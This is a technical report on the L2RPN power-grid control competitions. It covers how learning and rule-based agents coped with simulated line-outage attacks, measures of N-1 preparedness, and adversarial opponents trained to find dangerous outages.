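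GeometricOpponentMultiArea may also have removed the countdown that showed agents how long an attack would last. It renews its attacks at every step and reports a duration of one step each time, regardless of the attack's true length. If the simulator sets the countdown from this number, the agent would know only that the line is currently unavailable and would have to plan for an outage of unknown length, as a real operator often does after a fault.

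The attackable lines changed less than the grid did. A comment in the source of Grid2Op's documentation lists 22 attackable lines, which is 12% of the grid's 186 lines, compared with 17% in 2020. Going by the line numbers, the list still includes all ten targets from 2020, and the scenarios also take 20 of the 22 lines out for maintenance.

The attacks also gained a second use in 2023. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, whose agent ranked first, explains that agents had to raise an alert whenever they thought they might not cope with a line failure in the next hour. These alerts suited an unpredictable opponent better than the alarms of 2021 did, because an agent only had to judge whether it would survive an attack if one came, rather than predict a blackout that depended on an attack it could not foresee.

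| Competition | Lines in the grid | Attackable lines | Timing and duration | Lines under attack at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, robustness track | 59 | 10 | one a day, 4 hours | 1 |
| 2021, ICAPS | 59 | 10 | about one a day, 2 to 8 hours | 1 |
| 2022, WCCI | 186 | not documented | not documented | 1 |
| 2023, Paris region | 186 | 22 | not documented | up to 3 |

The settings missing from the documentation should be in the configuration file that comes with each grid, where researchers can check them. Grid2Op's list of competition grids ends with the one from 2023. IRT SystemX's *PowerGrid Dataset* describes a further challenge that reused that grid but asked entrants to speed up the simulation of power flows, so there was no agent for an opponent to attack.

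## How did the competing agents cope with the attacks?

The Baidu agent won the 2020 robustness track with a score of 59.26, more than 12 points ahead of the runner-up. Marot and colleagues report that no agent earned the points reserved for cutting energy losses, so the practical maximum was 80, and the winning score was about three quarters of that.

| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu | 59.26 |
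| 2 | Huawei | 46.89 |
| 3 | State Grid of China | 44.62 |
| 4 | Geirina | 43.16 |
| 5 | tlEEmCES (Germany), rule-based | 41.38 |
| 10 | panda0246 (China) | 27.36 |

About 15 teams beat the organisers' rule-based "expert system", which scored 25. But in nine of the 24 weeks, no agent reached the end. If the Baidu agent completed all of the other 15 weeks, they contributed 50 points to its average score, and the remaining 9 points came from weeks in which it outlasted the do-nothing agent without reaching the end.

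Seven of the nine unfinished weeks fell between November and March, and the other two in April and October. The opponent attacked about once a day all year, but consumption was higher in winter, so the remaining lines had less spare capacity to take over the flow of a lost one.

### What an agent did when it lost a line

The leading agents shared most of their tactics. All of the top ten simulated actions before taking them, eight used reinforcement learning, and nine combined switching with redispatching. They also followed a few fixed rules about when to act.

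Most of the time, the agents left the grid alone. They intervened only when a line's load factor passed a threshold, which was 0.9 for the Huawei agent, according to Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) in *Managing power grids through topology actions*. If an attack left every line below the threshold, the agent waited for the disconnected line to become available again. The Baidu agent reconfigured substations 299 times in the whole test, or about 12 times per scenario, and the Huawei agent 173 times.

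Once a line passed the threshold, the agent had to find a remedy quickly. Lehna and colleagues count 66,918 possible substation actions on this grid, almost 98% of them at a single substation where many lines meet. At the roughly 1.6 milliseconds per simulated step estimated earlier, trying every action once would take nearly two minutes. An agent could do that about 17 times in the 30 minutes it had for the entire test.

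All the teams therefore cut the list of possible actions to 1,000 or fewer in advance. Huawei's team ran a program that tried every action whenever the grid was in difficulty, and kept the actions the program chose most often. This gave 146 actions from ordinary runs and 62 from runs in which the program deliberately disconnected important lines. Simulating all 208 takes about a third of a second.

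In the learned agents, a neural network ranked the actions on the short list, and the simulator checked the most promising ones. The rule-based agents worked through the list without a neural network. A typical criterion was the lowest load factor on the most heavily loaded line.

When the attack ended, the agents reconnected the line as soon as the rules allowed. Many also returned the substations to their original configuration once the grid was calm, because a configuration that helps while one line is missing may work poorly when that line comes back or the next attack hits a different one. Lehna and colleagues tested this by having a rule-based agent simulate undoing its earlier changes whenever every load factor was below 0.8. The agent's average score on the 2020 test scenarios rose from 41.88 to 48.90, a gain larger than the gap between second and fifth place in the competition.

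Four of the top five agents also used redispatching, despite its cost. Marot and colleagues think it was probably necessary in the hardest scenarios, and one later comparison supports them. In *PowRL*, Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary (2022) tested a newer agent that only switched lines and substations. It survived 96.3% of the steps in one difficult March week, while the Baidu agent reached the end with redispatching.

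### Why was the Baidu agent ahead?

Marot and colleagues attribute the top agents' lead mainly to a good set of actions and the ability to plan several actions in a row. Each of the top three agents usually made a single substation change and then went back to doing nothing. But in more than 20% of its interventions, the Baidu agent made two or three changes in succession, and its longest sequence had six. The State Grid agent made up to 15 changes in a row and came third, so long sequences alone did not guarantee a good score.

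Baidu's team also used an evolutionary method to finish training its agent. This method tries random variations of the neural network's weights and favours those that do better, whereas most reinforcement learning calculates how to adjust each weight to increase the reward. Baidu's reward was how long the agent survived. By the middle of the competition, the three leading teams had stalled at about 45 points. Baidu's team introduced the evolutionary method in the final days and gained about 10 points.

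A simple reward also worked better in a more recent study. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent that searches through possible sequences of actions on a grid with 14 substations. It lasted for 98.43% of the steps with a reward based only on survival, compared with 92.83% with a more elaborate reward. These figures are only weak evidence of how well agents cope with attacks, because the task was to manage congestion on a much smaller grid. Zetto and colleagues still conclude that reinforcement learning is not sufficient without hand-written rules.

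The 2020 results also suggest that learning made a limited contribution. The fifth-placed agent used no learning, only simulations of a short, ordered list of actions, and finished about 3 points behind the third-placed agent. The Huawei team's rule-based agent scored between 40 and 45, a network trained to imitate that agent scored 40, and further reinforcement learning brought the network close to 50. Learning therefore added perhaps 5 to 10 points to the rule-based agent's score.

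### The week of 11 December

The Baidu agent gave the most impressive performance of the competition in scenario dec12.1, though it ended in a blackout. The agent had already survived two attacks when the opponent disconnected the very high-voltage line 26-30 in the early-morning attack described earlier.

The Baidu agent was the only one to survive the attack. It took 20 actions in those four hours, compared with its average of about 12 substation changes in an entire scenario. It spread them over seven substations and combined them into sequences of three to five. Because the rules allowed a change at only one substation per step, a sequence of five took at least 20 minutes, which is longer than the grace period for an overload. If a line was already overloaded at the start, the first actions had to relieve it while the agent was still setting up the rest.

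Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences super-human because human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. They base the label on this judgement, not on a test in which operators failed the same scenario.

A little later, the opponent attacked again and the agent failed to keep the grid running. Marot and colleagues believe that a human could most probably have handled this last attack. They conclude that such an agent is better suited to assisting an operator than to running a grid alone. An agent that survives the hardest attacks may also still fail against easier ones. The agent had learned which actions tended to work in training, and an attack that looks easy to an engineer may still put the grid in a state where the agent ranks actions poorly.

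### Could anyone have completed the unfinished weeks?

A blackout counts against an agent only if the agent could have prevented it. Marot and colleagues therefore examined the nine unfinished weeks and sorted them by what would have been needed to keep the grid running:

| Judgement | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Difficult, but feasible with topology actions alone | jan28.1, nov34.1, apr42.2, oct21.1 |
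| Feasible only with redispatching as well | feb40.1, mar07.2, dec12.2 |
| Nearly impossible with the actions available | nov34.2, dec12.1 |

They thought an agent would have needed voltage control or the ability to cut off some customers to prevent the last two blackouts, and the competition allowed neither. On this view, at least seven of the nine blackouts were failures of the agents rather than the grid.

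The description of dec12.1 as "nearly impossible" is hard to reconcile with the account of how that week ended. If a human could probably have dealt with the final attack, the Baidu agent had already survived the hardest part of the week. Marot and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but "nearly impossible" may refer to the attack on line 26-30, which stopped every other agent.

The sorting is also uncertain. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth, and they judged feasibility from the state of the grid near the time of the blackout. An agent that had acted differently a few hours earlier might have faced an easier problem, or even an attack on a different line.

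### 2021: less predictable attacks

In the 2021 competition, the attacks no longer followed a daily timetable, but the best agents did about as well as in 2020. The winner, Xd_silly, scored 59.80 for running the grid, which made up 70% of the total score, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, scored 54.69. Each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests for grid agents, cautions that every competition used different data, which makes such comparisons difficult. Still, there is no sign that the leading agents of 2020 relied on knowing when the next attack would come.

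The two agents failed in seven of the same weeks. Six of those have the same labels as weeks that no agent completed in 2020, so the organisers may have reused some of the underlying data. If they did, calling nov34.2 "nearly impossible" was too pessimistic, because SupremaciaChina lasted almost six days in it. In dec12.1, however, both agents failed after five and a half hours.

Marot and colleagues found that when an agent failed without sending a useful alarm, the blackout often came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. In six of the 16 failures, the agent's best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, too late to earn credit.

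Other failures developed more slowly. In two of the weeks, the agents kept the grid running when the line was lost, but it blacked out hours later, towards the end of the attack. A test that checked the grid only immediately after each loss would have counted both cases as successes.

Early one evening in a January week, SupremaciaChina began a long series of actions that moved the grid further from its original configuration, and the grid then failed. Xd_silly took four actions that evening and kept the grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week. SupremaciaChina was a rule-based agent that looked for the best next action. Xd_silly used a neural network to predict the effects of actions, explored combinations of up to four, and simulated the best of them before acting. Planning ahead probably helped, although the two agents may have lost different lines.

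According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, if no switching action helped, Xd_silly tried redispatching and finally considered disconnecting lines. The agent averaged 23.5 actions a week, compared with 26.5 for the runner-up.

### 2022 and 2023: the larger grid

The most detailed figures on survival under attack in 2022 come from the winning team. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) tested several versions of their agent on 52 weeks not used in its training. They ran each week with ten random seeds, which determine the simulator's random draws, including those for the attacks, for a total of 520 runs per version. These results are separate from the official ranking.

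| Agent | Share of steps survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% |
| Switching: the network's first choice | 50.4% |
| Switching: best of 2,000 simulated actions, no learning | 61.1% |
| Switching: best of the network's top 25 after simulation | 65.3% |
| Redispatching and curtailment only, no learning | 74.5% |
| Switching and redispatching combined | 82.1% |

The network did badly without simulation, worse even than a brute-force search. But simulating only the 25 actions it ranked highest worked better than simulating all 2,000. The brute-force search considers only an action's immediate effect, whereas the network had learned something about later effects. This helps to explain why every leading agent of 2020 combined a short list of good actions with simulation.

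Redispatching and curtailment alone kept the grid running longer than any of these switching agents. Dorfer and colleagues also tested a version that could look into the future of each scenario while it searched for switching actions, but it still survived only 76.9% of the steps. There was therefore a limit to how long switching alone could keep this grid running under attack, at least with 2,000 actions to choose from. Adding switching to redispatching and curtailment still helped the agent survive longer, and it reduced the average amount of redispatching and curtailment per step from 988 MW to 396 MW.

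Agents that did not use learning also did well in the official ranking. According to the survey, the runner-up searched a list of 314 switching actions by brute force and used a conventional optimisation method for redispatching. Its developers had tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on this result. The third-placed agent never reconfigured substations. At each step, it simulated 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatching and chose the best.

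A team called LJN won the 2023 Delft competition with an agent that combined learning with the same kind of optimisation. The team extended the method that Huawei's team had used in 2020 to select actions, making one list of actions for ordinary overloads, another for lines under attack, and a third to prepare the grid for possible attacks.

### Learning, rules and luck

It is hard to tell from a competition whether learning helps an agent survive attacks, because the agents differ in many other ways. Lehna and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving a rule-based agent and a learned agent the same 508 actions and the same rules for reconnecting lines and restoring the original configuration. They ran both agents on the 24 test weeks of 2020 with 30 random seeds.

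The rule-based agent averaged 48.90 and the learned agent 49.12, a difference well within what chance could produce. The learned agent needed less computing time because its network found a suitable action sooner. This advantage would matter more on a larger grid with more actions to check. Both agents had more difficulty from November to March than in the summer, as the competitors had in 2020.

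A similar comparison on the larger 2022 grid was slightly more favourable to learning. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports average scores over 20 seeds of 37.91 for a rule-based agent and 37.13, 39.40 and 41.26 for three agents with a learned component. The best agent's lead over the rule-based one is probably real, since it is about three times its standard error, but it is only 3.35 points.

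The spread between seeds in Lehna and colleagues' experiment matters at least as much as the averages. The learned agent scored from 41.82 to 58.69 on the same 24 weeks, and the rule-based agent's range was almost identical. The seed affects which lines the opponent attacks and when, so much of this spread is presumably due to chance. The organisers of the 2020 competition ran each final submission only once.

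If the agents of 2020 varied as much, the scores of two equally good agents would typically differ by about 6 points. Baidu's lead of 12 points would then be fairly convincing, but the order of the teams from second to fifth place could easily be due to chance. The leading teams did finish in the same order in the validation phase, which gives the ranking some support.

The same caution applies to later claims of small improvements. Chauhan and colleagues report that PowRL, their learned agent, beat the Baidu agent by 61.48 to 61.05 on a hidden set of 24 weeks, of which each agent completed 16. On a second, public set, the Baidu agent led by 61.06 to 59.69, although PowRL completed eleven weeks and the Baidu agent ten. Both differences are too small to show which agent is better.

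The Huawei agent's results differed much more between the two sets. It scored 52.42 on the hidden set, completing 13 weeks, but only 3.96 on the public set, where it completed none. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the agent was overfitted, or adapted too closely to its training conditions. A software problem is another possibility, since Lehna and colleagues also got poor results when they ran the agent on a newer version of Grid2Op.

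Completing a week once is also weak evidence that an agent can handle that week. Lehna and colleagues' learned agent completed only four of the 24 weeks (two in May and two in July) under all 30 seeds. In each of the other 20 weeks, at least one draw of attacks led to a blackout.

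## Did the agents prepare for the loss of a line, or only react to it?

An agent can handle the loss of a line by preventive action, taken before the loss, or corrective action, taken after it. In the earlier example with lines A, B and C, one agent might move production closer to the town in the morning, before A fails. Another might make the same change after A fails, just before B trips. Both complete the scenario, so they receive about the same score.

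A grid operator could have confirmed at noon that the first agent's grid would survive the loss of line A, whereas the second agent's grid depended on an untested remedy. An agent with neither preparation nor a remedy can also survive and score well by luck, if the day's attack comes at a quiet hour or hits a harmless line.

### Simulating every loss

To measure preparation separately, Omnes and colleagues ran several agents on the 24 test weeks of the 2020 robustness track with the opponent switched off. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines, without letting the agent respond, and checked whether any line in the grid became overloaded. Each attackable line i received a stability score S_i of 1 if its loss caused no overload and 0 otherwise. These simulations, 20,160 for a full week, are needed only for the evaluation.

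The ten scores then have to become one number, which Omnes and colleagues call the N-1 reward. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and add them up with decreasing weights:

R = Σ w_j S_(j), with w_j = exp(−λ (j − 1) / (n − 1))

Here n is the number of attackable lines, S_(1) is the lowest score, S_(2) the next lowest, and so on. The decay parameter λ sets how quickly the weights fall. If λ is zero, all lines count equally, and R divided by n is a plain average. If λ is very large, only the worst line counts. Omnes and colleagues chose an intermediate λ, so that the worst 20% of the lines carry 95% of the weight.

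The worst 20% of ten lines is the worst two. Each weight is r = exp(−λ/9) times the one before it, so the first two weights make up (1 − r²) / (1 − r¹⁰) of the total. Setting this to 0.95 gives r ≈ 0.224 and λ ≈ 13.5. The worst line then has 77.6% of the weight, the second 17.4%, the third 3.9%, and the other seven about 1% between them. The scores below are divided by 1.29, the sum of the weights, to put them on a scale from 0 to 100%.

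| Lines whose loss causes an overload | Plain average | N-1 reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.3% | 0% |

The N-1 reward is therefore much closer to the worst case than to the average. This suits its purpose, since a grid with one fatal weakness isn't secure. But partial progress barely raises it. An agent that reduces the number of dangerous lines from four to two gains less than 5 percentage points.

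Averaging over time can also produce odd rankings. Suppose one agent always has one dangerous line, while another has none for a quarter of the time and three for the rest. The second agent averages more than twice as many dangerous lines but gets the higher N-1 reward, 26% against 22%. The plain average would put the first agent ahead, 90% to 78%.

The stability score is 0 whether losing a line pushes another line to 101% of its limit or starts a cascade. It also covers only the moment after the loss, so a configuration that passes at 6 a.m. may fail at 9 a.m. if the line is still out.

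### How prepared were the agents of 2020?

The Baidu agent was clearly the best prepared. Its average N-1 reward was higher than every other agent's at all times of the week, and it led in almost all of the 24 scenarios. The Huawei and State Grid agents, which came second and third in the competition, did about as well as a baseline that only reconnects lines. The Huawei agent noticeably outperformed this baseline only on some nights. An agent from the WCCI competition, where there was no opponent, did slightly worse than all the others in almost every scenario.

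The N-1 reward tended to fall when consumption was high. Omnes and colleagues report a correlation of −0.5 between grid load and the reward's rate of change. In several of the heavily loaded weeks, no agent kept the grid secure for long. Agents are therefore least prepared when an attack does the most damage.

Omnes and colleagues also compared the Baidu agent with the reconnection baseline on each of the ten attackable lines. For every line, a loss was less likely to cause an overload when the Baidu agent was running the grid. The Baidu agent therefore does better on this measure however the lines are weighted, including in a plain average.

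The same check isn't possible for the Huawei and State Grid agents, because the paper gives no line-by-line results for them. They may have had fewer dangerous lines than the baseline without gaining much N-1 reward, for the reason given above. The paper also doesn't explain how steps after a blackout were counted. If they were left out, the baseline's average would come mostly from easier hours, since it only reconnects lines and tends to fail when the grid is under strain. The other two agents would then look worse by comparison.

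The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because successive five-minute steps are nearly identical and one bad afternoon can count dozens of times. Omnes and colleagues call the intervals negligible because of the large number of observations, but the 24 weeks are a better guide to the real sample size. Even so, a lead on all ten lines and in nearly all the weeks is hard to attribute to chance.

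### Where did the Baidu agent's preparation come from?

The Baidu agent never simulates the loss of a line, and nothing else in its design makes it prepare for one. According to *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), a neural network picks 100 candidate switching actions, the simulator tries each one, and the agent takes the action that gives the lowest maximum load factor at the next step.

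This rule can favour the less secure option. Suppose one configuration has a maximum load factor of 0.80 now and 1.20 after the worst loss, while another has 0.90 now and 0.98 after the worst loss. If both are among the 100 candidates, the agent chooses the first configuration, although only the second is N-1 safe.

The preparation must therefore be indirect. Some of it may be a by-product of low load factors, which leave the remaining lines more room for the power that a lost line was carrying. The network may also have learned which configurations tend to last, because its training rewarded survival on a grid under attack, with 10,000 runs in each round. Redispatching is a third possible cause. The Baidu agent used it and the Huawei agent apparently did not, and a change in production relieves the lines for as long as it stays in place. The N-1 reward can't separate these causes.

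### Did the other agents rely on correction?

Omnes and colleagues found the results of the Huawei and State Grid agents disappointing, given their high competition scores. They believe these agents most probably relied on corrective action, which the N-1 reward ignores and the study did not measure.

The way the agents worked fits this explanation. The highest load factor in the example grid is 0.75, below the Huawei agent's threshold of 0.9, so the agent would leave the grid as it is, even though losing A would overload B and losing B would overload A. But Marot and colleagues report that all the teams used rules of this kind, so the threshold alone doesn't explain why the Baidu agent was better prepared than the rest.

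The competition scores don't establish that the Huawei and State Grid agents beat the reconnection baseline by responding better to attacks rather than by preparing better for them. On the attacked grid in Omnes and colleagues' tests, the two agents scored 52 and 45, and the baseline scored 11. In the WCCI competition, which had no attacks, they scored 64 and 74, and the baseline scored 26. Their lead was about as large without attacks as with them, so much of it probably came from handling ordinary congestion. Clearing an overload takes similar skills whatever caused it, so it is still plausible that the agents were better at responding to attacks.

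A direct test would remove a line, let the agent respond, and see whether the grid lasts until the line can return. Grid2Op's documentation sketches code for such a test, which disconnects each line in turn at the start of a period and runs the agent to the end without letting it reconnect the line. The code would need two changes to measure how well an agent corrects for a loss. It stops at the first overload, even one that appears before the agent has acted, so it would have to allow for the grace period. It also removes the line only at the start, while the documentation's definition covers a loss at any time in the period.

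The corrected test would be practical to run. Removing each of ten lines at every hour of a week, for four hours each time, takes 80,640 steps. At the competition's limit of about 37 milliseconds per step, that is 50 minutes for one week and 20 hours for all 24 weeks. Comparing the result with the N-1 reward would show how many of the dangerous losses the agent could recover from.

### Holding correction fixed

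Another approach is to compare two agents that respond to a loss in the same way and differ only in what they do beforehand. An experiment in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) comes close to this. It simulated separate days on a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Twice a day, an opponent disconnected one of six lines for four hours.

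Both rule-based agents in the experiment stayed idle until a load factor reached 0.97. The greedy agent then simulated every switching action and took the one that gave the lowest maximum load factor. The N-1 agent also simulated each action together with the loss of each line on a list, and took the action with the best worst-case result. During an outage, the greedy agent took over from the N-1 agent, so both agents responded to the loss using the same rule.

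| Agent | Days completed without outages | Days completed with surprise outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.8% | 46.6% | none |
| Greedy | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
| Neural network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Neural network with N-1 agent as backup | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.09 s |

When lines were lost, preparation cut the share of failed days from 18.2% for the greedy agent to 7.6% for the N-1 agent. The two agents performed almost equally when no line was lost, so the N-1 agent's advantage didn't come from running the grid better in general. However, it took about twice as many actions as the greedy agent on the undisturbed grid.

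The greedy agent completed about 95% of days or more when one of the attackable lines was missing for the whole day. It had much more trouble when the same lines went out for a few hours without warning. The grid could evidently be run without any one of them, but the agent had often put it in a configuration that depended on the line it was about to lose.

The experiment also shows that a network can learn some of this preparation. De Jong and colleagues trained one to imitate the N-1 agent on the full grid and the greedy agent on grids with a line missing. Used alone, the network survived surprise outages better than the greedy agent, without simulating anything and in about a thousandth of the time. Part of this gain may come from better responses during outages, since the network also controlled the grid then. The version with a backup did better than the N-1 agent itself, which imitation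 doesn't explain. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network favours common actions, and that these are common because they work in many situations.

The evidence from the competition's own grid is weaker. Lehna and colleagues searched for switching actions that kept load factors low after the loss of a line, and added 300 of them to the 208 on the Huawei team's list. The rule-based agent tried the new actions first. Its average score on the 2020 test weeks rose from 38.44 to 41.88 over 30 random seeds, a difference too large to be chance. But the agent also had more than twice as many actions to choose from, which may account for some of the gain. The agents with the new actions also spread their actions across more substations than the original version, which took over 80% of its actions at only five.

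### Is correction enough?

There is a good case for ignoring preparation and judging an agent only by whether it can recover from a line loss. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes real operators as combining corrective action with preventive and emergency procedures, and EU law allows a grid to need a remedy after a loss. Waiting also avoids preparing for losses that mostly never happen. By this standard, the N-1 reward is too strict, because it gives a 0 to a loss that one switching action would fix.

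An agent that only reacts to the loss of a line has little or no time to find a remedy. The worst overloads trip a line before any agent can respond, and the others leave only a few steps. Searching only after the loss also gives no assurance beforehand that a remedy exists, even if the agent's searches have succeeded so far. Recovery from one attack is little evidence that an agent will recover from another. In its December run, the Baidu agent survived one severe attack but not the next.

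De Jong and colleagues' results are also evidence against relying on correction alone, at least with a greedy rule, though a better corrective agent might have narrowed the gap. It is probably most sensible to require an agent to prepare for the line losses it cannot correct and allow it to leave the others until they happen. Checking this requires simulating each loss both with and without a response.

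Some later work enforces part of this requirement through rules instead of leaving it to training. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) restricts the agents to actions that provide "structural N-1 security", meaning that the loss of a single line doesn't automatically black out the grid. This is much weaker than ordinary N-1 security, since the loss may still cause overloads that the agents have to clear. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) assesses the security of a learned agent by N-k screening, which covers the loss of several elements.

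### Preparing for the opponent instead of the loss

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent attacks, rather than prepare for the loss of a line or react to it. The controller was built for the 2026 L2RPN AI4RealNet challenge, which was based on the 2023 competition and had a separate opponent in each of three regions. As in the published code of GeometricOpponent, an opponent cancelled its attack if any attackable line in its region was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line switched out in each region whenever the expected load allowed it.

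Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested the effect on 764 scenarios. With the trick, attacks fell from 2,378 to 62 and completed scenarios rose from 679 to 706. However, the controller gave up three lines to achieve this, which leaves the grid with less redundancy, and it failed 33 scenarios that it completed without the trick. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say that the figures measure exposure to attacks, not the ability to withstand them, and that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the missing redundancy.

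The same rule penalized reconnecting a lost line, which is the most natural response. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by a program that did nothing. It also faced almost three times as many attacks, because every time it restored an attackable line, it made the region open to attack again. Its lower survival alone therefore doesn't show that reconnecting lines is harmful.

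The controller also prepared for real losses that it knew about in advance. Up to an hour before planned maintenance, it simulated the loss of the line and changed the grid's configuration if the result looked dangerous. This raised the number of completed scenarios from 689 to 706, although the controller needed this step in only 68 of them.

Learning to prepare for line losses was harder when their timing was unknown. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models to predict which of several actions would leave the grid able to survive a line loss 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, simple classifiers ranked them correctly only 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their final controller used no learned component. This result applies only to the models and inputs they tried. De Jong and colleagues' network had an easier task because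 its grid was much smaller and it could copy an expert that had already simulated the losses.

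## What does an opponent trained to attack find?

The scripted opponents attacked every agent by the same rule, regardless of its weaknesses. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues instead trained opponents to attack particular agents. Their main targets were the KAIST agent, which had won the WCCI 2020 competition without facing any attacks, and the Baidu agent, which had won the robustness track. The organisers had lacked reliable agents like these in 2020.

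### Training against a frozen agent

Pan and colleagues froze the agent, meaning that its neural network stayed the same while the opponent learned. For the opponent, a frozen agent is simply part of the environment, since its way of responding to a lost line never changes. When an attack is due, training proceeds as follows:

1. The opponent observes the state of the grid and picks a line.
2. The simulator disconnects that line.
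3. The agent observes the new state and responds as it normally would.
4. The simulator computes the result, and the opponent receives the negative of the agent's reward.

If the agent were learning too, the best attack would keep changing. Freezing it leaves only the opponent's half of the two-player game. With θ for the agent's parameters, θ′ for the opponent's and J for the agent's average total reward, the opponent has to find

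min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′), with θ fixed

The solution is the worst opponent for this one agent. It may differ from ψ*, the worst opponent for the best possible agent.

The agent's reward at each step is a constant minus the cost of running the grid. It is positive while the grid is up and zero after a blackout, so the opponent does best by causing a blackout early. Pan and colleagues also discounted future rewards by 1% per step, which makes an early blackout even more important. If the agent earned the same reward at every step, it would collect about 76% of a full run's discounted total before a blackout at 12 hours, but only 7% before a blackout at seven steps.

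The opponent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a network in small steps towards the choices that earned more reward. To discourage large steps, PPO stops rewarding an update once the probability of a choice has moved by a set amount, which was 2% here.

The opponent could attack once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could choose from about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, because no agent could have responded. As they describe it, the opponent chose only among lines and could not hold back an attack, so it learned only where to attack.

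### How much did learning add?

Pan and colleagues compared the learned opponent with two scripted ones that attacked equally often. One chose lines at random, and the other favoured heavily loaded lines, as the 2020 opponent did. Each test used ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, with standard errors over three trials.

| Opponent | KAIST agent, 14-substation grid | KAIST agent, larger grid | Baidu agent, larger grid |
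|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 ± 25 | 738 ± 26 | 864 ± 0 |
| Random | 343 ± 19 | 55 ± 8 | 104 ± 4 |
| Weighted random | 322 ± 39 | 44 ± 4 | 155 ± 11 |
| Learned | 160 ± 4 | 35 ± 6 | 7 ± 1 |

The two larger grids have the same number of lines and substations but come from different competitions, and Pan and colleagues warn against comparing results across columns. The table therefore does not show that the Baidu agent was weaker than the KAIST agent under learned attacks.

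On the larger grid, random attacks alone cut the KAIST agent's survival by 93%, to 55 steps. The learned opponent cut it to 35 steps, but that is only nine fewer than under the weighted-random opponent, a gap that could easily be chance. In a separate set of runs, the agent lasted 46 steps against the learned opponent and 44 against the weighted-random one. The scores in the main experiment do favour the learned opponent. On a scale where an agent that does nothing on an undisturbed grid scores 0, the KAIST agent scored about −68 under random attacks, −70 under weighted-random attacks and −81 under learned attacks. But the agent fails so quickly under random attacks that a learned opponent has little room to do better.

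Random attacks greatly understated how quickly an attacker could defeat the Baidu agent. The agent completed all ten scenarios when nothing attacked it and lasted 104 steps under random attacks, but it lasted only 7 steps, or 35 minutes, against the learned opponent.

The Baidu agent also survived longer when the opponent favoured heavily loaded lines than when it chose lines evenly. The agent had trained for a competition whose opponent favoured heavily loaded lines, so it may have learned to handle those losses. Or a high load factor may be a poor guide to which loss is dangerous. The learned opponent was not bound to choose lines by load and could learn which ones were dangerous from the blackouts that followed its attacks.

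In one example, the learned opponent disconnected the line between substations 2 and 3, which pushed three other lines over their limits. The random opponent's attacks typically caused no overload. In *Automating Power Networks*, a workshop version of the study, Pan, Lee and Zhang present the results as the first evidence that learned opponents are effective against agents that run power networks.

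### When did the first attack come?

An average of 7 steps is hard to reconcile with a limit of one attack per 50 steps. Pan and colleagues write that the opponents cannot attack immediately. If this means that the first attack comes at step 50, the Baidu agent would have lasted at least 50 steps in every scenario, because it never failed without an attack. The KAIST agent's average of 35 steps would also be very hard to explain.

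The first attack must therefore have come much earlier, usually within the first few steps against the Baidu agent. The paper doesn't give the exact time. "Cannot immediately attack" may mean only that the opponent had to skip the first step or wait after each attack. Alternatively, the authors may have counted steps from the first attack, although the figure of 864 for undisturbed runs counts from the start of the scenario.

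If the steps are counted from the start, few of the Baidu agent's runs can have reached a second attack. Ten runs averaging 7 steps total 70 steps, so at most one could have lasted 50. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' statement that the learned opponent caused a blackout with a single attack in most runs.

Those 70 steps cover less than six hours of grid operation, all from the opening minutes of ten scenarios. Omnes and colleagues had found the Baidu agent better prepared for line losses than its rivals over whole weeks, but here it had almost no time to change the grid before the attack. The agent could not rescue the grid from some early losses, but the test doesn't show how it would have coped with the same losses on the second day, after it had reconfigured the substations and redispatched the plants.

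With so few steps, an exhaustive search could also have found these attacks. The opponent could attack about ten lines, so the ten scenarios had only about 100 possible first attacks. Running the agent for 50 steps after each one takes 5,000 steps, or about three minutes at the competition's speed limit of 37 milliseconds per step. This search would have found every early attack that led to a quick blackout and shown whether the agent was vulnerable to attacks on one line or on eight, which an average survival time does not show.

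A learned opponent becomes more useful when several attacks build on each other. Four attacks in a row, each on one of ten lines, can form up to 10,000 sequences, and the state of the grid before each attack depends on how the agent responded to the previous one. The KAIST agent on the small grid may be an example, since it survived 160 steps on average, long enough for about three attacks.

### Do the attacks work on other agents?

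Pan and colleagues call the attacks described so far white-box attacks because they assume the attacker has access to the agent's parameters. The label is slightly misleading, since the opponent learns from the results of its attacks and does not need to inspect the agent's network. The attacker only needs a copy of the agent that it can run as often as it likes.

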